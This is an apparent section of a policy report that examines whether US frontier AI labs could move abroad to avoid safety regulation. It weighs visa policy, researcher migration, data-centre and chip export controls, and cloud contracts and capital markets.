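In September 2025, President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition. A month later, the immigration agency limited the fee to workers outside the United States, which spared most foreign graduates of American universities. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* tracks the court challenges. A judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as an unlawful tax in June 2026. In July, an appeals court refused to let the government keep charging the fee during the appeal (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B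 visa fee ruling*).

Trump extended the fee for another year in September anyway. Less than two weeks later, a judge in a third case blocked it on procedural grounds. By late November the government had suspended the fee while the litigation continued, and Fredrikson, a law firm, doesn't expect a final decision from the appeals court until 2027. The administration has also proposed a regulation that would charge $103,265 for every petition under the cap, which would apply to the Stanford graduate whom the first version didn't cover.

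The fee deterred employers while it applied. The International Bar Association's *The H-1B cap season in 2026* (2026) reports that only 70 employers had paid it by March, and that the government had granted no national-interest exemptions in six months. The White House says registrations by large IT outsourcing firms fell by 92%, according to Kulkarni's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year* (2026). But employers still applied for enough visas to fill the quota, according to Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026), so the policy changed who got the visas more than how many the government issued.

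Part of that change comes from a second reform. The March 2026 lottery was the first to give better odds to workers whose pay is high for their field. Everhem's *The Real Reason H1B Registrations Crashed 38 Percent* puts the share of winners with an American master's degree or higher at 71.5%, up from 57% the year before. Because the fee and the new lottery arrived together, the raw figures can't separate their effects. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Effects of the New $100,000 Fee and Wage-Weighted Lottery* (2026) tried to separate them by simulation, using registrations from an earlier year. It estimated that the fee would apply to about 60% of all registrations but to only 6.5% of those for former students at American universities. Only 1% of the workers subject to the fee had doctorates. In the simulation, most of the rise in winners' pay came from the lottery.

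For a frontier lab, the two changes together may have been mildly helpful. Spread over the six years that an H-1B can last, the $100,000 fee is about $17,000 a year. That is less than 9% of the average tech wage in the Bay Area, and lab researchers earn far more than that average. Their high pay also gives them extra entries in the lottery, while outsourcing firms that used to submit many of the entries have dropped out. The lab's problem is that it can't promise a candidate in Bangalore or Zurich that she'll be able to start in San Francisco next autumn, so it may find it simpler to hire her in London.

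### What companies did when they could not get visas

Companies have faced this choice before. Glennon (2019), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, matched visa records with confidential government data on 2,263 American multinationals, including how many people each employed in every foreign country. She then used two events that made visas scarcer.

The first was a cut in the H-1B cap from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Before then the cap had been too high to matter. Glennon compared companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers in 2001 with companies that hadn't applied for any. Employment at their foreign offices grew at similar rates until 2004, then rose 27% more at the companies that had relied on the visa. The gap widened as the cap became more restrictive. The response came almost entirely from the heaviest users, which had applied for at least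 16 H-1B workers for every thousand American employees.

Companies that depend on H-1Bs might differ from others in ways that also made them expand abroad after 2004, when the software industry was recovering from the dotcom crash. So Glennon used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, in which a computer picked which petitions the government would process. Companies that lost more of their petitions by chance then expanded faster abroad, and the effect was still visible years later.

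In a revised version of the paper, Glennon (2020) estimated that the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad for every visa it was refused. The rest of the work would go to someone in the United States or wouldn't get done. The most globalised companies hired 0.9 people abroad per refusal, so they could replace nearly all of the hires they lost.

The growth was strongest in India, China and Canada. India and China had many engineers whom companies could hire locally. Canada was a nearby place to put workers of any nationality whom the United States wouldn't admit. Microsoft opened a development centre in Vancouver in 2007 for roughly this reason. Research-intensive companies responded more than others, and companies that relied heavily on H-1B visas were 6% more likely to start research in a country where they had done none.

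Glennon's study is the best evidence available that a restriction at home can shift research abroad within the same company. Its data record where people worked, whereas the polls record only that founders say they are thinking about leaving. In the second test, chance also decided which companies the restriction hurt. In the pollution studies, researchers could only infer from trade figures that production had moved. However, Glennon's data cover ordinary multinationals and stop in 2014, before any frontier lab existed in its present form.

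Companies' responses to visa limits are weak evidence of how labs would respond to safety rules. A visa limit stops one person from working in one place, and a company can escape it completely by employing her somewhere else. In the inequality for when moving is worthwhile, e is then close to 1, and the one-off cost M is little more than the cost of a desk in an office the company may already have. A safety rule applies to a model or a training run. If California required a lab to prove that its model was safe before training it, the lab would still have to comply if it hired its next researcher in Vancouver but kept control of the training in San Francisco. The companies in Glennon's study also didn't have to move their headquarters or existing staff. On average, she found no clear shift in the share of their workforce that was abroad, although the shares in India, China and Canada grew.

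Some safety rules could, like visa limits, push part of a lab's work abroad. If a law banned a type of experiment in the United States, such as training models to find software vulnerabilities, a lab could give that project to its London team and leave everything else where it was. Glennon's results suggest that the labs with the largest foreign offices would do this most quickly. Regulators who counted only company headquarters would miss the move.

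### Which countries would take them

Several governments have tried to offer researchers an alternative to the United States. Britain's Global Talent visa suits AI researchers unusually well because applicants endorsed by an approved body don't need a job offer and can change employers freely. Canada runs a fast track for technology workers, and in July 2023 it also offered work permits to 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas. Applicants filled the quota within two days. They wanted a fallback in case their American visas failed, and many may never have used the permits. The European Union's Blue Card generally requires a job offer above a minimum salary, and holders who move to a second member country usually have to apply again.

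These schemes work well for a scientist who has chosen to move. A lab bringing 2,000 employees would have a harder time. Engineers who keep a training cluster running may have few publications or prizes to show an endorsing body, and employees' partners need the right to work too. Staff from countries with poor relations with the host country may face long security checks. A government that badly wanted the lab could waive much of this, but the lab would then depend on a political promise for every foreign employee.

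China began offering its K visa to young science and technology graduates in October 2025. Applicants don't need an invitation from a Chinese employer, though the rules published at the launch didn't make clear how far the visa allowed ordinary employment. Recruiters probably matter more for researchers of Chinese origin, who need no visa if they have kept their citizenship. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise politics* describes a ByteDance booth at the 2025 NeurIPS conference with recruiters who spoke English and Chinese. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has offices in San Jose and Seattle as well as Beijing, so a researcher can join a Chinese company without leaving the West Coast.

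China has also made it harder for some people who work in AI to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Neither report describes a published law, so it is hard to know how many people the limits affect. Someone considering a job in Beijing would still have to consider that she might be unable to attend conferences abroad, or to leave China if she changed her mind.

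### How many have gone back to China

Sheehan and Zhuang tracked the 100 people in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who had taken their first degree in China and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. That annual loss of a little over 2% is low for a period that included visa delays, pandemic travel bans, and criminal cases against Chinese scientists, many of which collapsed.

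The measure classes institutions by where they have their headquarters, so a researcher who moved from Microsoft in Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed. The true number living in China could be somewhat higher. The sample of 100 is also small, and everyone in it had already published at a top conference by 2019. People finishing doctorates now have had less time to settle and have better job prospects in China. The Economist interviewed young researchers who had recently returned to China. Some still thought America was the better place to do research, and some complained about long hours in China, but on balance the job market and being near their families mattered more to them.

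The ten who returned were also unusually influential, and one such departure can help a foreign rival more than many ordinary ones. Yang Zhilin, for example, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, went back to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Its Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them.

More people may never come to the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang think a growing share of the best Chinese students now stay in China for graduate school and work, although the 2022 survey doesn't give an exact figure. This loss doesn't appear in a count of departures, and it strengthens China's labs even if no American lab or researcher moves.

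### Individual departures and a lab's relocation

In all of this evidence, the reasons people give for leaving are visas, suspicion from the authorities, family and the quality of the job on offer. None of these studies mentions safety rules, which were mostly too new to affect the people in them. A safety rule also doesn't threaten a researcher's right to live in the country, though it could still drive some people out. If the government froze the largest training runs for a year, someone whose whole career is in scaling up models might accept an offer from a lab in Paris or Beijing, since moving to another American lab wouldn't avoid the freeze.

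Such departures would amount to relocation only if they became very common. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers of foreign origin who leave American institutions at the rate in the Carnegie sample, about 23 in the first year. If a strict rule doubled that rate and the lab never replaced anyone, it would take about fifteen years to lose half of them. Those who left would also scatter among employers in several countries, while the lab would keep its model files and most of its staff.

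For a lab to relocate, thousands of people would have to choose to move at about the same time, and another country would have to admit them all. Foreign staff would risk their US immigration status by leaving, and American staff would need visas for the first time. A safety rule could plausibly cause some researchers to leave and a lab to hire more of its new researchers abroad, as the companies Glennon studied did. The evidence on researchers gives little reason to think that a safety rule would make a lab relocate, unless the rule stopped frontier work at home altogether. Even then, researchers who moved to London or Toronto would need somewhere to train their models.

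## How data centres and chip supply tie labs to the United States

Training a frontier model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. A single chip would need centuries to do this, so labs divide the work among tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips must exchange results after every step, and if the links between them are slow, expensive hardware sits idle. Labs therefore pack the chips close together and join them with very fast networks. A cabinet of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more than 100 kilowatts and produces more heat than fans can easily remove, so pumps circulate liquid past the chips.

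Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates the size of these data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures their computing capacity in H100 equivalents, a unit based on a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. In late November 2026, the five sites with the most power were all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
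|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The page's power estimates for data centres fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so they indicate a site's general scale but can't reliably rank sites of similar size. A lab doesn't necessarily devote a whole site to one training run, because it also uses the same machines to run experiments and answer customers' queries.

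The sites are growing quickly. In August 2024, the largest by Epoch AI's count was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with computing power equivalent to 80,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much.

### Where the machines are

Anthropic's largest known site is New Carlisle, which Amazon owns. Anthropic also uses Colossus 1, an older site that belongs to its rival SpaceXAI. OpenAI's largest known site is Abilene. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly train in their own data centres.

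Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of all AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. Epoch AI estimates each country's share from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, so trade records show where they go next. Epoch AI then adds an estimate of the chips that China makes for itself. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the US share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are less powerful.

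Customs records can't show where smugglers take a chip after it clears the border. In a separate report, Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Even so, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used an older method based on a database of known computing clusters instead of trade records, found a similar American share of about 75%. More important for relocation, the paper warns that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, since customers can rent many of these systems remotely.

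American labs already use data centres far from their offices. Texas has 15 of the sites that Epoch AI tracks, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. California isn't among the leading states. A researcher can start a training run in Indiana from San Francisco or from Austin. Data centres therefore tie a lab to the United States but hardly at all to California, where the pool of researchers is a much stronger reason to stay.

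For the same reason, a California rule that covered only training on machines inside the state would miss most frontier models, even if no lab moved anything.

### The chip chain

A lab that moved abroad would need a supply of chips, and the American government can interfere with that supply at several points.

American companies design most AI chips, and US export law applies to these companies directly. Nvidia sells the most, and AMD is a smaller competitor. Epoch AI reports that Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, and that Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs Amazon's with outside help from Marvell and Alchip.

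AI chips are made mostly in Asia. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors on its most advanced production lines and packages them with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors busy. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make most of that memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Epoch AI tracks advanced processor wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the three critical components in the supply of AI chips.

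The United States claims authority over much of this foreign production through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made in Taiwan can need an American export licence if its maker used certain American technology or equipment, and advanced chip factories depend on both. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the latest changes, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that the rule for advanced chips still applies to shipments anywhere in the world.

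A lab couldn't easily get around this by designing its own chip, because it would still need TSMC or a similar manufacturer to make it. American rules presume that an advanced processor is meant for a data centre, and therefore subject to the controls, unless the companies involved can show otherwise. In November 2026, the government gave designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to do so.

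ASML, a Dutch company further back in the supply chain, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, extended American authority over chipmaking equipment produced abroad with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). But blocking ASML's sales would be a slow way to hurt a lab, because it would take no chips away from a data centre in Canada or France. It would matter if the host country wanted to build its own chip industry, as China does, but even then the effect would take years.

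China's difficulties suggest how hard it would be to replace the American supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of Colossus 2's. Smuggling couldn't fill the gap either. By Epoch AI's median estimate, all the chips smuggled over several years would amount to less than half of Colossus 2, even if they were gathered in one place.

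The shortage of chips adds to the US government's power, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues. If Nvidia had chips to spare, a lab might find resellers with stock, but when every chip already has a buyer, a lab that loses its place in the queue may wait a long time for chips.

American influence is weaker over chips that have already left the country. The government can threaten to cut off an owner's future supply, but it can't seize half a million processors in a Norwegian data centre. It also needs foreign companies and governments to cooperate. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan have largely cooperated against China, which they have their own reasons to worry about, but they might be less willing to help punish an American lab for moving to Britain.

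### What the export rules now require

As of December 2026, American export rules would do little to stop a lab from moving to a close ally, but they would make a move to China much harder. The current rules, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November.

Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and to two older groups of countries that include the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The November rule extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. Britain, Canada, France and Japan are on none of these lists, so a lab could currently equip a data centre near Toronto without a licence.

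Licence requirements also depend on where a company has its headquarters. In the five newly added countries, companies based in the United States don't need a licence as long as the exporter files certain reports. An American lab can therefore put chips in Malaysia fairly easily, but it would lose that exemption if it moved its headquarters to London. Moving to Beijing would restrict it much more. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China need a licence for advanced chips even when the chips are going to another country. A lab that moved its headquarters to China would therefore need American permission to equip a data centre in Canada.

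Until November, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips in other countries over the internet, as Epoch AI noted in its work on smuggling. The new rule requires a licence when a data centre abroad provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each, which is less than a thousandth of what Abilene has. A lab that moved to Beijing therefore couldn't count on renting chips in Malaysia.

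The controls have changed with politics, even for China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows licensed sales of some chips to China, up to half the number of the same product sold to American customers. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that this could permit sales of up to a million chips, mostly Nvidia's H200, and give Chinese labs about four times as many chips, adjusted for computing power, as China could make that year. Exporters must certify that the sales won't reduce supply for American customers, which could keep the actual number far lower.

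The US government has considered much broader limits. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the files that hold some trained models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and repealed it in November. But the Commerce Secretary can still extend the licence requirement to more countries, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Britain and Canada are open destinations because the US government chooses to keep them open. How likely it would be to reverse that choice in response to a lab's departure is a political question, and it also has emergency powers that go well beyond chip exports.

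### Rebuilding one gigawatt abroad

Suppose a lab wants to reproduce one gigawatt of its American computing capacity in another country, using Nvidia's GB200 chips. The estimates below come mainly from American projects. Several are from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which models the finances of data centres in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

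| Requirement | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Just under 500,000 | Abilene ran about 100,000 on slightly more than 200 MW in December 2025 |
| Computing capacity | About 1.2 million H100 equivalents | Abilene's present ratio of capacity to power |
| Cost | $35 billion to $57 billion | New Carlisle; OpenAI's Stargate programme |
| Power connection | 1.2 to 1.4 GW | Epoch AI's standard allowance for cooling and other overheads |
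| Time until the first chips run | 22 months to 3 years | Averages in most of the countries in the Carnegie study |

The lower cost comes from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which repeats an Epoch AI estimate of $35 billion for New Carlisle. That site uses Amazon's own chips, so the lab in the example would probably pay more. The higher figure comes from Quartz (2026), which reports that Stargate had planned about seven gigawatts of capacity for more than $400 billion, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. If Stargate's gigawatts include the power for cooling, the cost per gigawatt of chips is higher.

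Building in a country with cheap land or labour saves little, because computing equipment accounts for most of a data centre's cost and sells for about the same price everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that speed matters far more. An average project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. Most of the other countries studied take two to three years, and Germany is the slowest.

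Abilene received its first chips in June 2025 and took about 17 months to reach 824 megawatts. At that pace, a lab that won approval for a foreign site today would need three and a half to five years to reach a full gigawatt there. A site that size may no longer be exceptional by then, since Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin to reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028.

The lab's losses during construction depend on whether it can keep its American machines. In the Carnegie model, a full 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a gigawatt site would earn almost $2 billion a month if revenue scales with size. If the US government cut the lab off on the day the lab announced its move, the lab would lose access to machines that would rent for $48 billion over the two years before its first foreign chips ran. For comparison, 1.2 million H100 equivalents is about 70% of the compute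 that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI in May 2026. A lab that lost that much of its compute could hardly serve its customers, let alone train a new model.

The lab would lose far less if it could keep using its American machines until the new ones were ready. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $550 million over its lifetime, which scales to $5.5 billion for a gigawatt site. A lab would lose that much by choosing a country where construction takes a year longer, but this is little more than one year's burden under the hypothetical approval rule. Data centres therefore tie a lab to the United States much more strongly if the government is willing to cut off a departing lab's access to them than if it lets the lab keep using them until it has replacements.

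### Building the next machines elsewhere

The example also assumes that the lab has to replace machines it already has, but it will replace most of them soon wherever it is. By January 2026, Nvidia's B300 chip brought in most of the company's AI revenue and the H100 less than a tenth, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The world's total AI compute has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continues, today's machines will make up about 9% of the total in two years. Growth may be slowing, as the compute sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, today's machines would still make up only 16% of the total in two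 years.

A patient lab could use this turnover to move gradually, keeping its American sites but ordering every new chip for a site abroad. After two years, it would do most of its computing outside the United States. M, in the inequality for when moving is worthwhile, would be close to zero for data centres because the lab would have bought those chips anyway. The lab could gradually shift staff to London at the same time.

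A lab that relocated would need large enough sites abroad. Europe's AI data centres will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, with projects of about a gigawatt in France and Portugal. The forecast assumes that developers will complete most of what they have announced, which Europe's record gives some reason to doubt. In June 2025, the month the Abilene site received its first chips, the European Commission collected 76 expressions of interest in a programme of "AI gigafactories", but construction had not begun a year later. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than the New Carlisle site.

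The Gulf states can build faster, and the United Arab Emirates has the shortest construction time of the ten countries in the Carnegie study. It also has the energy and capital to keep expanding. But chips going there need an American licence, and war in the region could damage or delay the sites. If the conflict with Iran delayed projects by a year and a half, the country would fall to fourth place in the model. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that adversaries may increasingly see such sites as targets. Malaysia already has large data centres in Johor, but a foreign lab would now need a licence for chips there too.

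For now, the trend favours the United States. Its share of new compute in early 2026 was higher than its average since 2022, and the five largest sites that Epoch AI expects by 2028 are all American. Together they would have about 9 gigawatts, more than four times the capacity expected in all of Europe at the end of this year. The lead could still shrink because of crowded power grids, permitting rules and political opposition, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They calculate that a one-year delay to American projects would put the United States behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. American policy also encourages some building abroad, and CNAS argues that American labs need data centres in allied countries to get enough capacity.

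A lab that moved abroad might not need data centres there. It could move its researchers and leadership to Toronto and rent data centres in Texas, much as DeepMind's researchers in London already use machines elsewhere. This might be enough to escape a rule on companies that operate in the United States, but it wouldn't help against a federal rule on training, because the training would still take place in Texas.

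Labs also can't take rented chips abroad. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from cloud companies, and estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. To relocate their computing, the two labs would have to persuade their current suppliers to build abroad for them or find new suppliers.

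## How cloud partnerships and US capital markets hold labs in place

Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, the few companies that own cloud data centres at the largest scale. They have invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the two labs have promised to spend far more on their cloud services. A lab that wanted to move would therefore have to negotiate with companies that supply its computing, own shares in it and build AI models of their own.

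### How an independent lab pays for its computing

A young lab sells shares privately to investment funds. As its bills grow, it turns to large cloud companies, whose investments tend to come with a commitment from the lab to buy their services. According to GeekWire, Microsoft had put $13.8 billion into OpenAI by October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 under an agreement that also committed Anthropic to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Much of a lab's money goes back to its investors in this way. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* examined a set of OpenAI accounts with $34 billion in costs and found that close to half had gone to Microsoft.

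Chip suppliers provide credit too. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay Broadcom's quarterly chip rent with notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt. Anthropic can't draw any of the $42 billion as cash, so it couldn't use this credit to pay for a move. Augment describes a separate deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone have been raising about $36 billion of debt for a company that would buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The reported sites include New York, Texas and Louisiana. Lenders who had counted on chips in Texas would have reason to object if Anthropic wanted to ship them to Norway.

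OpenAI and Anthropic dominate this kind of spending. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. These totals include contracts that set a ceiling on spending, so the labs may end up paying much less.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025, it replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, under an agreement that left it with about 27% of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure (Microsoft, 2025).

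OpenAI had outgrown a single supplier. It had already committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, far more than Microsoft would want to finance, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025).

The October deal still required OpenAI to offer its API, which other companies use to build on its models, only on Azure. In April, Microsoft (2026) also dropped that condition, so OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud company. Its products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap. Under the old terms, those payments would have lasted until an expert panel agreed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, but that condition is gone (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's April announcement doesn't mention the $250 billion commitment.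 AIStockWire still counted it in November, but OpenAI has published no filing that would show whether it can cancel.

If OpenAI moved its research and leadership to Toronto, it would still owe Microsoft the revenue share. Microsoft would also keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Under the October terms, that licence covers model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Customers in the United States could still buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, an American company that also trains its own models. If an American safety rule applied to anyone who offers a model in the country, Microsoft would have to comply with it for OpenAI's models even after OpenAI had left.

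Exclusivity would have made a move harder, because OpenAI would have needed Microsoft to build any data centres it wanted abroad. Without exclusivity, OpenAI can sign with a Canadian or French data-centre company. The remaining terms are mostly about money and access to technology, and Microsoft has announced none that specify where OpenAI must work.

### What Anthropic has promised its suppliers

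Anthropic published much more about its contracts when it prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes contract terms from the filing. The table combines these terms with the higher minimums from an amended version, reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
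|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; can also cancel some undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

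The first three suppliers can demand their minimums even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, as long as they deliver it. If Anthropic moved to London and stopped using Amazon's machines in Indiana, it would still owe Amazon the minimum. The three minimums add up to 22 times $12.5 billion, which was the whole burden that a lab escaped over five years under the hypothetical approval rule in the inequality for when moving is worthwhile.

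That comparison assumes the worst case, in which Anthropic gets nothing for its money. If it could keep using the American machines from London, it would be paying for computing it needed anyway, and the contracts would add almost nothing to the cost of moving. It might also be able to spend some of the money abroad, since all three companies have data centres in other countries. Stanford HAI lists a Google plan to invest $6.4 billion in Germany between 2026 and 2029 and a Microsoft pledge of $17.5 billion for India. Whether spending there would count towards Anthropic's minimums depends on contract wording that isn't public. If the US government ordered Amazon to stop serving Anthropic, a court might or might not excuse Anthropic from paying.

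Anthropic has also tried to avoid depending on any one supplier. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that Anthropic built over several years to spread its work across four makers' chips and several clouds. This software would make it easier to add a foreign supplier. Anthropic has also begun leasing data centres more directly, with partners that secure the land and power and run the buildings. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years. These leases free Anthropic from depending on rivals that might keep scarce chips for themselves, but a long lease ties it to one place more firmly than a cloud contract does.

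### What a partner could use to block a move

A partner's shares would give it little power to stop a lab from leaving. Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon's stake to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, though each investor can waive its own cap. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock. Microsoft has a larger stake in OpenAI, at 27%, but it is still a minority owner. Microsoft may have negotiated a right to approve certain decisions, but its public summaries don't mention one.

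Future funding gives partners more influence. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, but it can defer some of the money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon will provide a further $15 billion in $5 billion instalments as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A move that interrupted sales or delayed new data centres could therefore deprive Anthropic of funding when it needed it. When $6.2 billion of older loans fall due, Amazon could also recover them by keeping some of what it owes Anthropic under other contracts.

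A change-of-control clause lets one party end a contract, or demand early repayment, if the other gets a new owner. It could apply if a foreign company bought a lab or if the lab created a new foreign parent company for itself, although these clauses often exempt reorganisations that leave the same shareholders in charge. It wouldn't normally stop a lab from opening an office in Toronto and moving its managers there. Contracts also commonly bar a company from transferring its rights to another without the other party's consent, so a lab that created a new company in Canada might have to ask Amazon to accept that company as the customer.

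Outsiders can't tell how much protection of this kind the partners have. Microsoft's summaries of its OpenAI deals mention no change-of-control clause. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, including chip prices, revenue targets and units of capacity. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits in the original filing includes financing agreements and a chip lease but no contract for cloud services, so the agreements most likely to specify the machines' location are the hardest to check. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named in both the prospectus and the partner's filing. Akamai, for instance, had disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic that the prospectus didn't mention.

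The partners would also hurt themselves by cutting a lab off. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. A hyperscaler that lost such a customer would have empty data centres and a less valuable stake. Without a government order, it would probably rather serve a lab that had moved to Toronto than lose it. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have their headquarters, most of their top managers and much of their property in the United States, so they would have to obey an American order to stop serving the lab, even from a data centre in Frankfurt.

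### Where the capital is

If a lab's American backers withdrew, it would have to replace them. Private investors have put much less money into AI companies outside the United States, according to Stanford HAI's figures for 2025.

| Region | Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | Generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $163.6 billion |
| Europe | $20.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
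| China | $12.4 billion | $1.5 billion |

Private investors put $5.9 billion into AI companies in Britain and $4.4 billion into those in France. The United States received 83% of the world total, and 96% of the total for generative AI. Anthropic's computing cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, a year of computing would cost about $22 billion, more than private investors put into all European AI companies in 2025.

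Full-year regional figures for 2026 aren't available yet, but two of Anthropic's deals suggest that the gap hasn't closed. In February it raised $30 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In November its Nasdaq listing raised another $81.3 billion for the company and its selling shareholders, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing alone raised almost four times Europe's total for 2025.

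These figures understate what China could spend. State-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, and in March 2025 the government announced a $138 billion fund for AI and other technologies. The table also leaves out what large companies such as Alibaba spend from their own profits. The Chinese government might be willing to fund a lab that moved there, but the lab would then depend on one very powerful investor instead of many.

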